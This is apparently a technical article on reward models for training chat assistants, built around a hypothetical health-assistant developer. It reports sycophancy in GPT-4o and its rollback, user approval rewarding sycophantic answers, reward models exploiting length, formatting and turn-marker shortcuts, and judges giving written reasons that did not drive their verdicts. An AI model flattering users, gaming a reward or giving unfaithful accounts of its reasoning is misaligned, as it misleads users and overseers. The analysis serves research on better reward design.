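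The failure of the checks is better documented. Offline tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model liked it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up is likely to do well on it whether or not it has improved. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

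OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Three days later, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results looked good, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

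Long-term satisfaction is hard to use as feedback. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts and thumbs-up on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active in the second week, but they warn that such long-term outcomes are difficult to predict from a single response. A user may also return every day to an assistant that gives bad advice. The change to the release process is the more convincing remedy because it gives somebody the authority to overrule users' approval.

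### When approval and quality diverge

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy first, one given no special instructions, and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. About 400 people discussed policy questions with the model or got its comments on their emails. In a separate test of facts, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

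People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A reward based on these ratings would have penalized the most accurate version and barely distinguished the other three. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. People also judged the versions on opinions and emails, not on the factual questions.

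People prefer agreement more clearly when they can compare assistants directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

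Thumbs ratings from real users show the same pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to look for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One sign was that Claude confirmed a questionable belief instead of challenging it. Among conversations with user feedback, those with this potential for distortion received thumbs-up more often than average. This is a correlation among users who chose to leave feedback, but a developer would train on feedback from those same users. Across 1.5 million ordinary conversations, about 5% of those on health and wellness had at least a moderate potential for such harm, a far higher share than for those on software.

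For the health developer, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer was good. A thumbs-down or an angry follow-up is more useful as a reason to send the conversation to a doctor, who can decide whether the answer was wrong or just not what the user wanted to hear.

### Correcting for people who don't react

Even if users approved only of good answers, their silence would be hard to interpret. A simple classifier treats every response without a reaction as a failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct this by treating a signal such as copying as the product of two hidden facts:

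copied = liked × inclined to act

Each factor is 1 or 0, so a user copies a response only when both are 1. A user who didn't copy a response was inclined to act but disliked it, liked it but wasn't inclined to act, or neither liked it nor was inclined to act. The method estimates the probability of each case.

The table compares dosing schedules and brief reassurance, two kinds of health answer that users like equally often. People tend to save a dosing schedule, but few copy the reassurance.

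| | Dosing schedule | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it | 70% | 70% |
| Users inclined to copy such an answer if they like it | 80% | 10% |
| Copied (liked and inclined to act) | 56% | 7% |
| Liked but not copied | 14% | 63% |
| Not copied, for any reason | 44% | 93% |
| Chance that an uncopied answer was liked | 14/44 = 32% | 63/93 = 68% |

The simple classifier would learn scores of 0.56 for the schedule and 0.07 for the reassurance, making the schedule appear eight times as good. The corrected method labels each copied answer 1 and each uncopied answer with the probability that the user liked it, which is 0.32 for the schedule and 0.68 for the reassurance. The average label is then 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.32 = 0.70 for the schedule and 0.07 × 1 + 0.93 × 0.68 = 0.70 for the reassurance. The method is "unbiased" in the sense that both averages match the true rate.

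In practice the developer doesn't know the 70%, 80% or 10% figures, so two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate them, one for liking and one for acting. In each training step, the method uses their current estimates to calculate the group probabilities, then updates both networks towards those probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested this correction on three public datasets with known labels, hiding some of the positive labels to imitate users who don't react. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot responses, the correction scored 0.52, compared with 0.15 for the simple classifier and 0.48 for the best other correction they tried. It helped most when few satisfied users reacted, and its lead over the simple classifier shrank to about 0.10 when 90% did.

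The guarantee holds only if the estimated group probabilities are right, and copying alone can't establish that. If 7% of users copy an answer, it could be that 70% like it and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 70% of those copy it. If the developer assumed the second when the first was true, the same calculation would return an average label of 0.10, with no sign of an error. A developer can find out which is true by asking a random sample of users, including those who did nothing, whether the answer helped. The users in these tests were simulated, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on real logs.

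The correction also recovers only what users like. If they like an assistant that agrees with them about ibuprofen, a perfectly unbiased reward model will learn that preference more accurately than a biased one and will reward agreement.

### Consent and privacy

Training on signals from users means storing the conversations around them, and often showing those conversations to strangers. Meta's annotators read curated conversations from real users. According to Nie and colleagues, automatic checks first remove material containing identifying details. Such details are harder to catch in health questions, because a rare disease, a small town and the date of an operation can together identify a person even without a name. The problem grows when a model learns from a user's whole history, as in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which leaves privacy-preserving personalisation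 to future work.

A user who presses thumbs-up on an answer about a headache hasn't obviously agreed to let a contractor read the conversation. The health developer could ask separately for permission to train on a chat and for permission to show it to a doctor. If the user later changed their mind, the developer could leave the chat out of the next round of training. Asking for permission could skew the data, since people who refuse may differ from those who agree. Questions about addiction, sex or mental illness would probably go missing first, and the developer would have to pay people to write realistic substitutes.

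## Reward models that score and reward models that reason

Doctors, judge models and users can label only a small share of the responses that a model writes during training, so a reward model has to score the rest. A generative reward model uses far more computation to write an assessment than a scalar model uses to produce a single number. The developer has to decide when the assessment improves the reward enough to justify the extra computation.

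### How a scalar reward model produces its number

As a language model reads a text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers that also reflects everything before that token. The new last layer of a scalar reward model has one weight for each number in this list. The reward for response y to prompt x is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

where h is the list at the end of the response, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Suppose the list had only three numbers, 0.5, −1 and 2, the weights were 1, 0.4 and 0.9, and b was zero. The reward would be 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 1.9, the score of the careful headache answer. Real lists have thousands of numbers. Training on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the new weights and usually the language model underneath them too.

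A reward model that only scores takes little compute because it doesn't generate text. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, it needs only one pass over the finished response, whereas a model that writes needs a new pass for every token. But it gives no reason for its score, so if the health assistant's careful answer scores 0.4 lower after the reward model's next update, the developer has to guess why.

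### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the value of clean data

By 2025, progress on open scalar models had stalled. Of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, and new loss functions brought no consistent gains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* therefore kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the data. It gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and cleaned them in two stages. The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs.

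1. People checked a set of pairs, called the gold set. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. Judge models labelled a larger silver set. The team trained a reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
3. For each gold pair, a program fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong response. Otherwise it fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right one. At p = 0.75, that makes two.
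4. Judge models labelled the fetched pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and the next round began.

The second stage used no human labour. The team accepted labels that matched the predictions of the best reward model from the first stage, and used judge models to re-examine the others. It then filtered the pairs again with a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. This left 26 million pairs. The team also reversed labels on discarded pairs and trained on those too, which raised the largest model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

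The team also tested parts of the method separately. Filtering by judge models alone raised the average score by just 0.1 points. Human labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also saw notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they could use search and other tools as well. After eight rounds, the full method reached 83.0, while a version without human guidance reached 74.5. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve the starting model. With 290,000 clean pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

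The team estimates that about 100,000 carefully chosen human labels are enough, and its sample budget assumes $0.50 per label. At the health developer's price of $23 per label, they would cost $2.3 million. A more affordable plan would use public data for general preferences and have doctors label only the medical pairs that the reward model gets wrong.

Skywork also used its reward models for reinforcement learning. Before this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training with the new reward model raised the average to 40.9. Of two older Skywork reward models, one raised it to 34.4 and the other lowered it to 31.6. Skywork ran these tests itself, but they are more relevant than leaderboard scores because they measure how a reward model affects the model trained with it.

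### Length, formatting and other shortcuts

A reward model trained on preference pairs can learn to use any feature that predicts people's choices. If evaluators often prefer longer answers with headings and lists, the model can learn to give higher scores for length and formatting, and reinforcement learning will then produce more of both.

RM-Bench tests for this by presenting answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The more elaborate answer is the better one in its easy comparisons and the worse one in its hard comparisons. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four rows come from Skywork's tests, and the last comes from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the report on a generative model with 32 billion parameters.

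| Reward model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Scalar | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | Scalar | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Generative | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |

The older Skywork model did worse than chance on hard comparisons, so style influenced it more than substance did. The newer 8-billion-parameter model shows that a scalar model can largely overcome this bias with better data. Its lead over RM-R1 is less certain because the two teams' tests don't match. Chen's team measured INF-ORM at 44.8% on the hard comparisons, nine points below Skywork's figure for the same model.

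A developer can reduce length bias by adding training pairs in which the longer answer is worse. The training data for RM-R1 included 8,504 pairs aimed at length bias. A developer can also estimate how much of the score comes from length and subtract it. Suppose that among answers doctors consider equally good, the reward rises by 0.3 for every 100 words. A careful answer of 200 words scores 1.9, and a padded version of 500 words scores 2.5. After the correction, the scores are 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3 and 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0, so the shorter answer wins. The estimate has to come from equally good answers, because useful content also adds length. A correction based on all answers would penalise an answer that is longer because it lists the signs of meningitis.

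Some shortcuts are invisible to readers. Chen and colleagues found one in an older Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. In about 30% of the pairs, the rejected response contained a marker that opens a new turn in a conversation, and the preferred response did not. A reward model could learn to look for the marker and ignore the answers. Chen's team dropped these pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2 started from a version of the same dataset. People rechecked it, but checking which answer is better doesn't reveal that a marker distinguishes the two responses.

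### RM-R1: solving the problem before judging it

Chen and colleagues based RM-R1 on existing language models. The main recipe starts from Qwen-2.5 and has two stages.

1. Stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received about 8,700 preference pairs with their labels and wrote out why the winner was better. RM-R1 learned to imitate these explanations.
2. RM-R1 wrote seven judgments on each of about 64,000 further pairs. A judgment earned 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it didn't. Group relative policy optimisation then made the better judgments more likely, with a KL penalty for drifting from the model of the first stage.

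If five of the seven verdicts match the label, the average reward is (5 − 2)/7 ≈ 0.43. The update therefore favours the full text of the five correct judgments over that of the other two. This applies the method of verifiable rewards to the judge, with the preference label in place of the known answer.

When RM-R1 judges a pair of responses, it first classifies the request. For requests that need reasoning, such as mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a few weighted criteria, compares the responses on each and picks the better one.

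One of the team's examples resembles the headache case. A user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response was a bare list of 11 items, and the other explained seven symptoms and advised seeing a healthcare provider. A version trained without the imitation stage gave relevance a 40% weight, left accuracy out of its criteria, and picked the list. RM-R1 gave accuracy a 40% weight, flagged "vision loss" and coloured skin lesions as atypical symptoms, and picked the explanation.

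Chen and colleagues present this as a success, and the verdict may well be right. But one of RM-R1's reasons is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight. The assessment also omits a point in the list's favour, since only the list mentions swollen hands and feet, which are often an early sign in babies. A doctor could notice these problems by reading the assessment, but not from a score alone.

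The written reasoning improved accuracy. When the team trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same data to give only the verdict, it averaged 77.4% on three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. Nearly all of the difference came from RM-Bench and RMB. On RewardBench, the verdict-only model scored 90.9% and RM-R1 scored 91.4%. Accuracy also rose as the team raised the limit on written reasoning from 512 tokens to 8,192.

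In May 2025, the best version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5% on these three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model tested. It did best on questions whose answers it could work out itself, scoring 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions. Two months later, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged about 92% on the same benchmarks without generating any text. It had trained on more than 350 times as many preference pairs as RM-R1, so reasoning seems most useful when labels are scarce.

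### DeepSeek-GRM: many judgments and a vote

RM-R1 picks a winner from two responses, so it can't rate a single response. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a generative model that can rate one. It writes principles suited to the request, criticises each response against them and scores it from 1 to 10.

The choice of principles affects how accurately a model judges responses. In an early experiment, the team asked an untrained Gemma model to judge difficult chat responses. It was right 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it had written itself, and 68.0% with principles the team had selected because they led to correct scores. The team therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM to write better principles.

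The first stage of training sampled several judgments of each item, discarded the wrong ones, and dropped items on which every judgment was right, since these were too easy. The model then learned to imitate the remaining judgments. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model gave the highest score to the response known to be best and −1 otherwise.

A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative model can choose different principles on each run. DeepSeek-GRM uses this variety by judging the responses k times, shuffling their order and adding up the scores:

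S_i = S_i,1 + S_i,2 + … + S_i,k

where S_i,j is the score that judgment j gives to response i. Suppose four judgments give the careful headache answer 8, 7, 4 and 6, and give the list of causes 5, 6, 8 and 7. The totals are 25 and 26, so the list wins. A second, scalar model, called a meta reward model, has learned to predict whether a judgment is correct. If it gives low marks to the last two judgments, perhaps because their principles rewarded the number of causes, the developer can drop them. The totals become 15 and 11, and the careful answer wins.

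A single sampled judgment was right 67.9% of the time, averaged over four benchmarks. Adding up the scores from eight judgments raised accuracy to 70.6%, and using 32 raised it to 71.0%. When the meta reward model chose which half of the judgments to keep, accuracy was 72.0% with eight and 72.8% with 32. Most of the gain came from the first eight judgments, and quadrupling the computation after that added less than a percentage point.

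### The two types compared

Most comparisons between scalar and generative reward models use models that also differ in size and training data, which makes the effect of the method hard to isolate. The DeepSeek team also trained a scalar model on the same base as its generative model, Gemma-2-27B, with as much of the same data as the scalar method allowed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments with the meta model |
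|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety and reasoning | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE Preference | Choices by real users | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE Correctness | Answers with a known solution | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

A single written judgment beat the scalar model by only 1.3 points on average, and it did much worse on problems with a known solution. This seems to conflict with RM-R1's strength in mathematics. A likely explanation is that RM-R1 solves the problem before it looks for faults, while DeepSeek-GRM writes a critique without necessarily working out the answer. If so, the kind of reasoning a judge writes matters more than whether it writes any. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues finds that, with the same base model, generative models usually do better on reasoning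 tasks, and that their accuracy as judges closely follows the base model's reasoning ability.

Scalar and generative reward models differ much more in speed than in accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained both types for NVIDIA's yes-or-no rewards and found the generative kind about 100 times slower. They used scalar models to compare different versions of their data and trained a generative model only on the version that worked best.

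Reinforcement learning adds to the computation because the reward model has to judge every response. Suppose the health developer uses 10,000 prompts and samples 16 responses to each. A scalar model makes 160,000 quick passes. A generative model that writes 1,000 tokens per judgment writes 160 million tokens, or 1.28 billion if it judges each response eight times. A model that can only compare pairs has 120 possible pairs per prompt. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these comparisons by comparing every response with one reference response. They run each comparison in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that comes first, which makes 32 judgments per prompt. The reward can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so two responses that both clearly beat the reference get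 the same reward, even if one is better.

Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid much of the delay by having the assistant write the next batch of responses while the reward model judges the current one. If writing takes 60 seconds and judging takes 50, each batch then takes about 60 seconds instead of 110. The developer still has to pay for the processors that do the judging. *RRC* (2026), which turns generative judgments into rankings and computes rewards from them, reports that training models of about 8 billion parameters cost about as much in total as an ordinary run.

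Evidence that generative rewards produce better models is still limited. *SHE* (2025) compared both types in one pipeline that trained a model to judge whether an online shop's search results were relevant. The scalar reward raised a combined accuracy measure by 0.27 points from a baseline of 77.04, and the generative reward raised it by 0.62. Supporters of reasoning would predict this order, but the gap is small and the task is very different from medical advice.

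### Are the written reasons the real ones?

A written assessment may not explain the verdict, because the model may have reached the verdict through some other cue and then produced reasons to fit. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models used hidden hints to answer questions but left the hints out of their written reasoning. RM-R1 learns from reasons written to fit a known verdict, because the stronger models that wrote them had already seen the label. When the DeepSeek team similarly revealed the best response in the prompt, the model sometimes skipped proper criticism, especially on reasoning tasks.

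A judge rewarded only for its verdict can earn full marks with bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore multiplies two rewards. One is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict earns zero overall. The other measures how well the judge's list of reasons matches a list from people. Suppose a doctor preferred the careful headache answer because it asked about a stiff neck and warned about daily ibuprofen. The judge lists three reasons, and the first and third match the doctor's. The share of reasons that match so far is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, and the reward for the reasons is the average, (1 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.83. If the matching reasons came second and third, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/2 ≈ 0.58.

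This method needs reasons written by people, which cost more to collect than labels. *Judging the Justification* (2026) does not need them. It samples several judgments with the same correct verdict, checks whether the reasons in each are valid and support the verdict, and trains the model to prefer the better-justified ones. *R-Align* (2026) also checks the reasons, and rewards the model only when both the verdict and the reasons pass.

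All these methods can make the reasons more accurate, but none proves that the reasons caused the verdict. A common test is to ask for the verdict with and without the written reasoning. If the verdict stays the same, the reasoning may have made no difference. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found this test unreliable, because models mostly repeated their answer when their initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when it was weak. A more direct test is to change the reasons. The health developer could edit an assessment to say that the list of causes includes the question about a stiff neck, then let the judge finish from there. If such edits never change the verdict, the assessment has no effect on it, though its factual claims can still be useful because a doctor can check them.

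### What developers disclose

Developers of open models now report using a mixture of rewards. In April 2025, the DeepSeek-GRM team still listed using its reward model in reinforcement learning as future work. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported using a generative reward model for general tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2, with separate criteria for each prompt. For Qwen3, in May 2025, Alibaba combined automatic rules, a language model that graded answers against a reference, and, for requests without a reference, a reward model trained on human preferences. Moonshot had Kimi K2 compare pairs of its own responses against written criteria. NVIDIA used a generative reward model to train Nemotron 3 Nano, and Z.ai combined rules, scalar models and generative models for GLM-5. Scalar models also remain in commercial use, for example as Meta's preference model for its social chatbots.

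OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety tests of their assistants, but not the type, size or training data of the reward models used to train the current ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the best closed assistants owe more to reasoning judges, cleaner preference data or something else. Reports from companies that disclose more don't settle the question either, because a company that changes its reward usually changes its data and base model at the same time.

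### Choosing a reward model

A scalar reward model is enough when the developer has plenty of clean labels, the new responses resemble the labelled ones, and a reader can see the difference in quality without working anything out. These conditions usually hold for judgments of tone, clarity and whether a response follows a simple instruction. A scalar model is also the practical choice for quick experiments with data and for runs that need millions of scores.

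Written reasoning is worth the extra compute when the judge has to calculate or check something, when labels are scarce, or when a person needs to review the verdict. For the health developer, these cases include any answer that gives a dose or combines two medicines.

Developers can also use reasoning only while preparing the data, then train a scalar model on the resulting labels. Skywork did this on a large scale. Its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.7 on the seven benchmarks, almost level with the 86.0 of the combined judge models that had helped label its data. But the judge models scored 89.6% on PPE Correctness against the scalar model's 83.4%, because it had learned most of their preferences but less of their ability to work out an answer.

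A reward model can also reason only when necessary. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to give a verdict in its first token and write out its reasoning only when its confidence was low. The model used 22.5% fewer tokens and had the best average accuracy in their tests.

Confidence alone would be a poor guide in medicine, because a scalar model can be confidently wrong about a drug interaction it never learned. The health developer should send the generative model every answer that mentions a dose or a combination of medicines, as well as the close calls. If these make up a tenth of the 160,000 responses, the generative model writes 16 million tokens instead of 160 million. Doctors can then read a sample of its assessments and look for claims like the one about vision loss.

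## Rewards computed from written criteria

A generative reward model usually picks its own criteria each time it judges, and nobody knows what they are until they read the assessment. One version of RM-R1 left accuracy out of its criteria for a question about sickle-cell disease. A developer can prevent this by writing a rubric beforehand and having a judge model apply it. Shan and Shao find signs of this practice in several recent commercial models. For example, Z.ai's criteria for GLM-5 cover creativity and consistency over a long dialogue.

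### From a rubric to a reward

Training on a rubric has four steps.

1. For each prompt, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight.
2. The model in training writes several responses to the prompt.
3. A judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0) for each response.
4. A program combines the marks into one reward, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

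Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data vendor Scale AI, combine the marks with this formula:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where c_j is the mark for criterion j and w_j is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 20 criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven.

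A rubric can also list faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase each fault as something to avoid, so a response that avoids it earns that criterion's weight. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for the headache question.

| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical help the same day if they have a stiff neck | +5 | Met |
| Asks how suddenly the headache began | +3 | Missed |
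| Tells the user to keep taking ibuprofen every day | −4 | Fault avoided |

The reward is (5 + 0 + 4) / (5 + 3 + 4) = 9/12 = 0.75. If the response had also told the user to keep taking ibuprofen, it would have scored 5/12, or about 0.42.

With this formula, even an empty response scores 4/12, because it avoids the fault. The developer could instead subtract 4 for committing the fault and divide by the positive weights alone. The response in the table would then score 5/8, and an empty one would score zero. Both formulas rank responses to the same prompt identically, so the choice matters little for group relative policy optimisation, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt.

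A verifiable reward is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion that checks the final answer. In some rubrics, such as the checklists described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a program verifies some items and a judge model marks the rest.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. For 160,000 responses with eight criteria each, this takes 160,000 judgments instead of up to 1.28 million. But the developer has no record of which criteria decided the score.

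### Rubrics from doctors and from models

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations, or roughly ten per conversation.

Rubrics written by doctors cost more than comparisons but can be used for longer. If a doctor needs half an hour to write ten criteria, each rubric costs the health developer about $115, so $230,000 would buy 2,000 rubrics or 10,000 comparisons. A comparison covers only two responses, but the developer can use a rubric to grade every response to its prompt, including those from later versions of the assistant. The rubric stays useful until all the responses get the same marks.

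Language models can write rubrics far more cheaply than people can. Gunjal and colleagues used them to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They gave the models a reference answer to each question as a substitute for an expert's guidance. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by sampling 16 responses per prompt and having GPT-4o-mini grade them against the rubrics.

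The main baseline gave the same judge no rubric and asked it to rate each response from 1 to 10. Training with rubrics and implicit aggregation achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that judge's biases. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has one correct option. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

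In another experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which came with the doctors' own rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
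| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |

Adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when there was no reference answer and by 4.2 when there was one. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed rating against a reference answer, but the table shows a lead of only 0.3 points. A good reference answer helped about as much as a rubric, and having both worked best. The health developer could therefore pay doctors to write model answers and have a language model turn them into criteria, if doctors check a sample.

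The team also tested removing parts of the rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the faults made no difference. This suggests that a doctor's time is better spent finding missing criteria than debating whether a weight should be 4 or 5. The result for faults is less convincing because a language model wrote them, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it couldn't predict which mistakes the assistant would make, whereas a doctor who has read 50 of the assistant's bad answers would know.

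### Criteria derived from preference pairs

Many developers already have large sets of preference pairs, which record the response people preferred but not why they preferred it. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) uses contrastive generation to recover possible reasons from these pairs. A language model receives the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and lists criteria that separate the two responses. These criteria include hard rules, which state explicit requirements of the prompt, and principles, which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning.

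The team then applies a consistency filter. The same language model judges the pair again using the rubric, and the team keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the original label. Finally, the team trains one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone, because a new pair has no label to show what the rubric should favour. It trains another model to judge pairs with these rubrics.

In one test, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reasoning judges picked a longer response that broke the limit. The rubric listed the limit as a hard rule, and the trained judge picked the shorter response.

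The 8-billion-parameter version of the rubric judge averaged 70.1% accuracy over ten sets of comparisons, 8.4 percentage points above the best baseline of similar size. The same base model reached only 57.7% when the team just prompted it to write a rubric and judge. Half of the ten sets test whether responses follow precise instructions, which hard rules are well suited to checking. On HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's set of general preferences, the lead over that baseline was only 1.8 points. The gain was also smaller when the judge's preferences were used to train another model. A Qwen model scored 23.8 on HealthBench after training on the rubric judge's preferences, 22.7 after training on RM-R1's, and 21.6 before training.

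The filter can easily pass a useless rubric, because a judge that guesses at random will match the label half the time. It can also pass a harmful one. If evaluators preferred the list of eleven headache causes, the rubric "names many possible causes" would predict their choice perfectly. ARGO, a related method, distils rubrics from an existing reward model, which may have learned the same preference.

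Liu and colleagues train the rubric writer and the judge separately. Xu and colleagues built on this work with Rubric-ARM, which uses reinforcement learning to train the two in turns. Each round starts with the judge, which gets a reward for picking the labelled winner and for addressing every criterion while the writer stays fixed. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer gets a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled winner and 0 if it doesn't. If both changed at once, neither would have a stable target. The judge goes first because a judge that hasn't yet learned to use rubrics would give the writer misleading rewards.

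This raised the average on the same ten sets from 70.1% to 74.8%. Starting with the writer gave only 72.4%. As a reward for online training, Rubric-ARM raised a Qwen model's average on tests of instruction following and chat from 46.8 to 55.4, while RM-R1 raised it to 52.3. Rubric-ARM also judged responses in about an eighth of the time a comparable RM-R1 model needed, because it uses short rubrics instead of long reasoning.

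### How far model-written rubrics fall short

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares model-written criteria with human ones on 1,147 difficult pairs of responses. In many pairs, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two rubrics, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. The table shows how often four of the seven judges tested picked the better response.

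| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Extra computation didn't help, as GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight.

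The five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. In one of their examples, a user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than one that asked. A similar rubric for the headache question would check the list of causes and give no credit for asking about fever.

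These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose model-written rubrics trained a model at least as well as the doctors' rubrics did. The most likely explanation is that their models had a reference answer when writing criteria, while the models in RubricBench saw only the prompt. RubricBench also consists of pairs chosen to mislead judges, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

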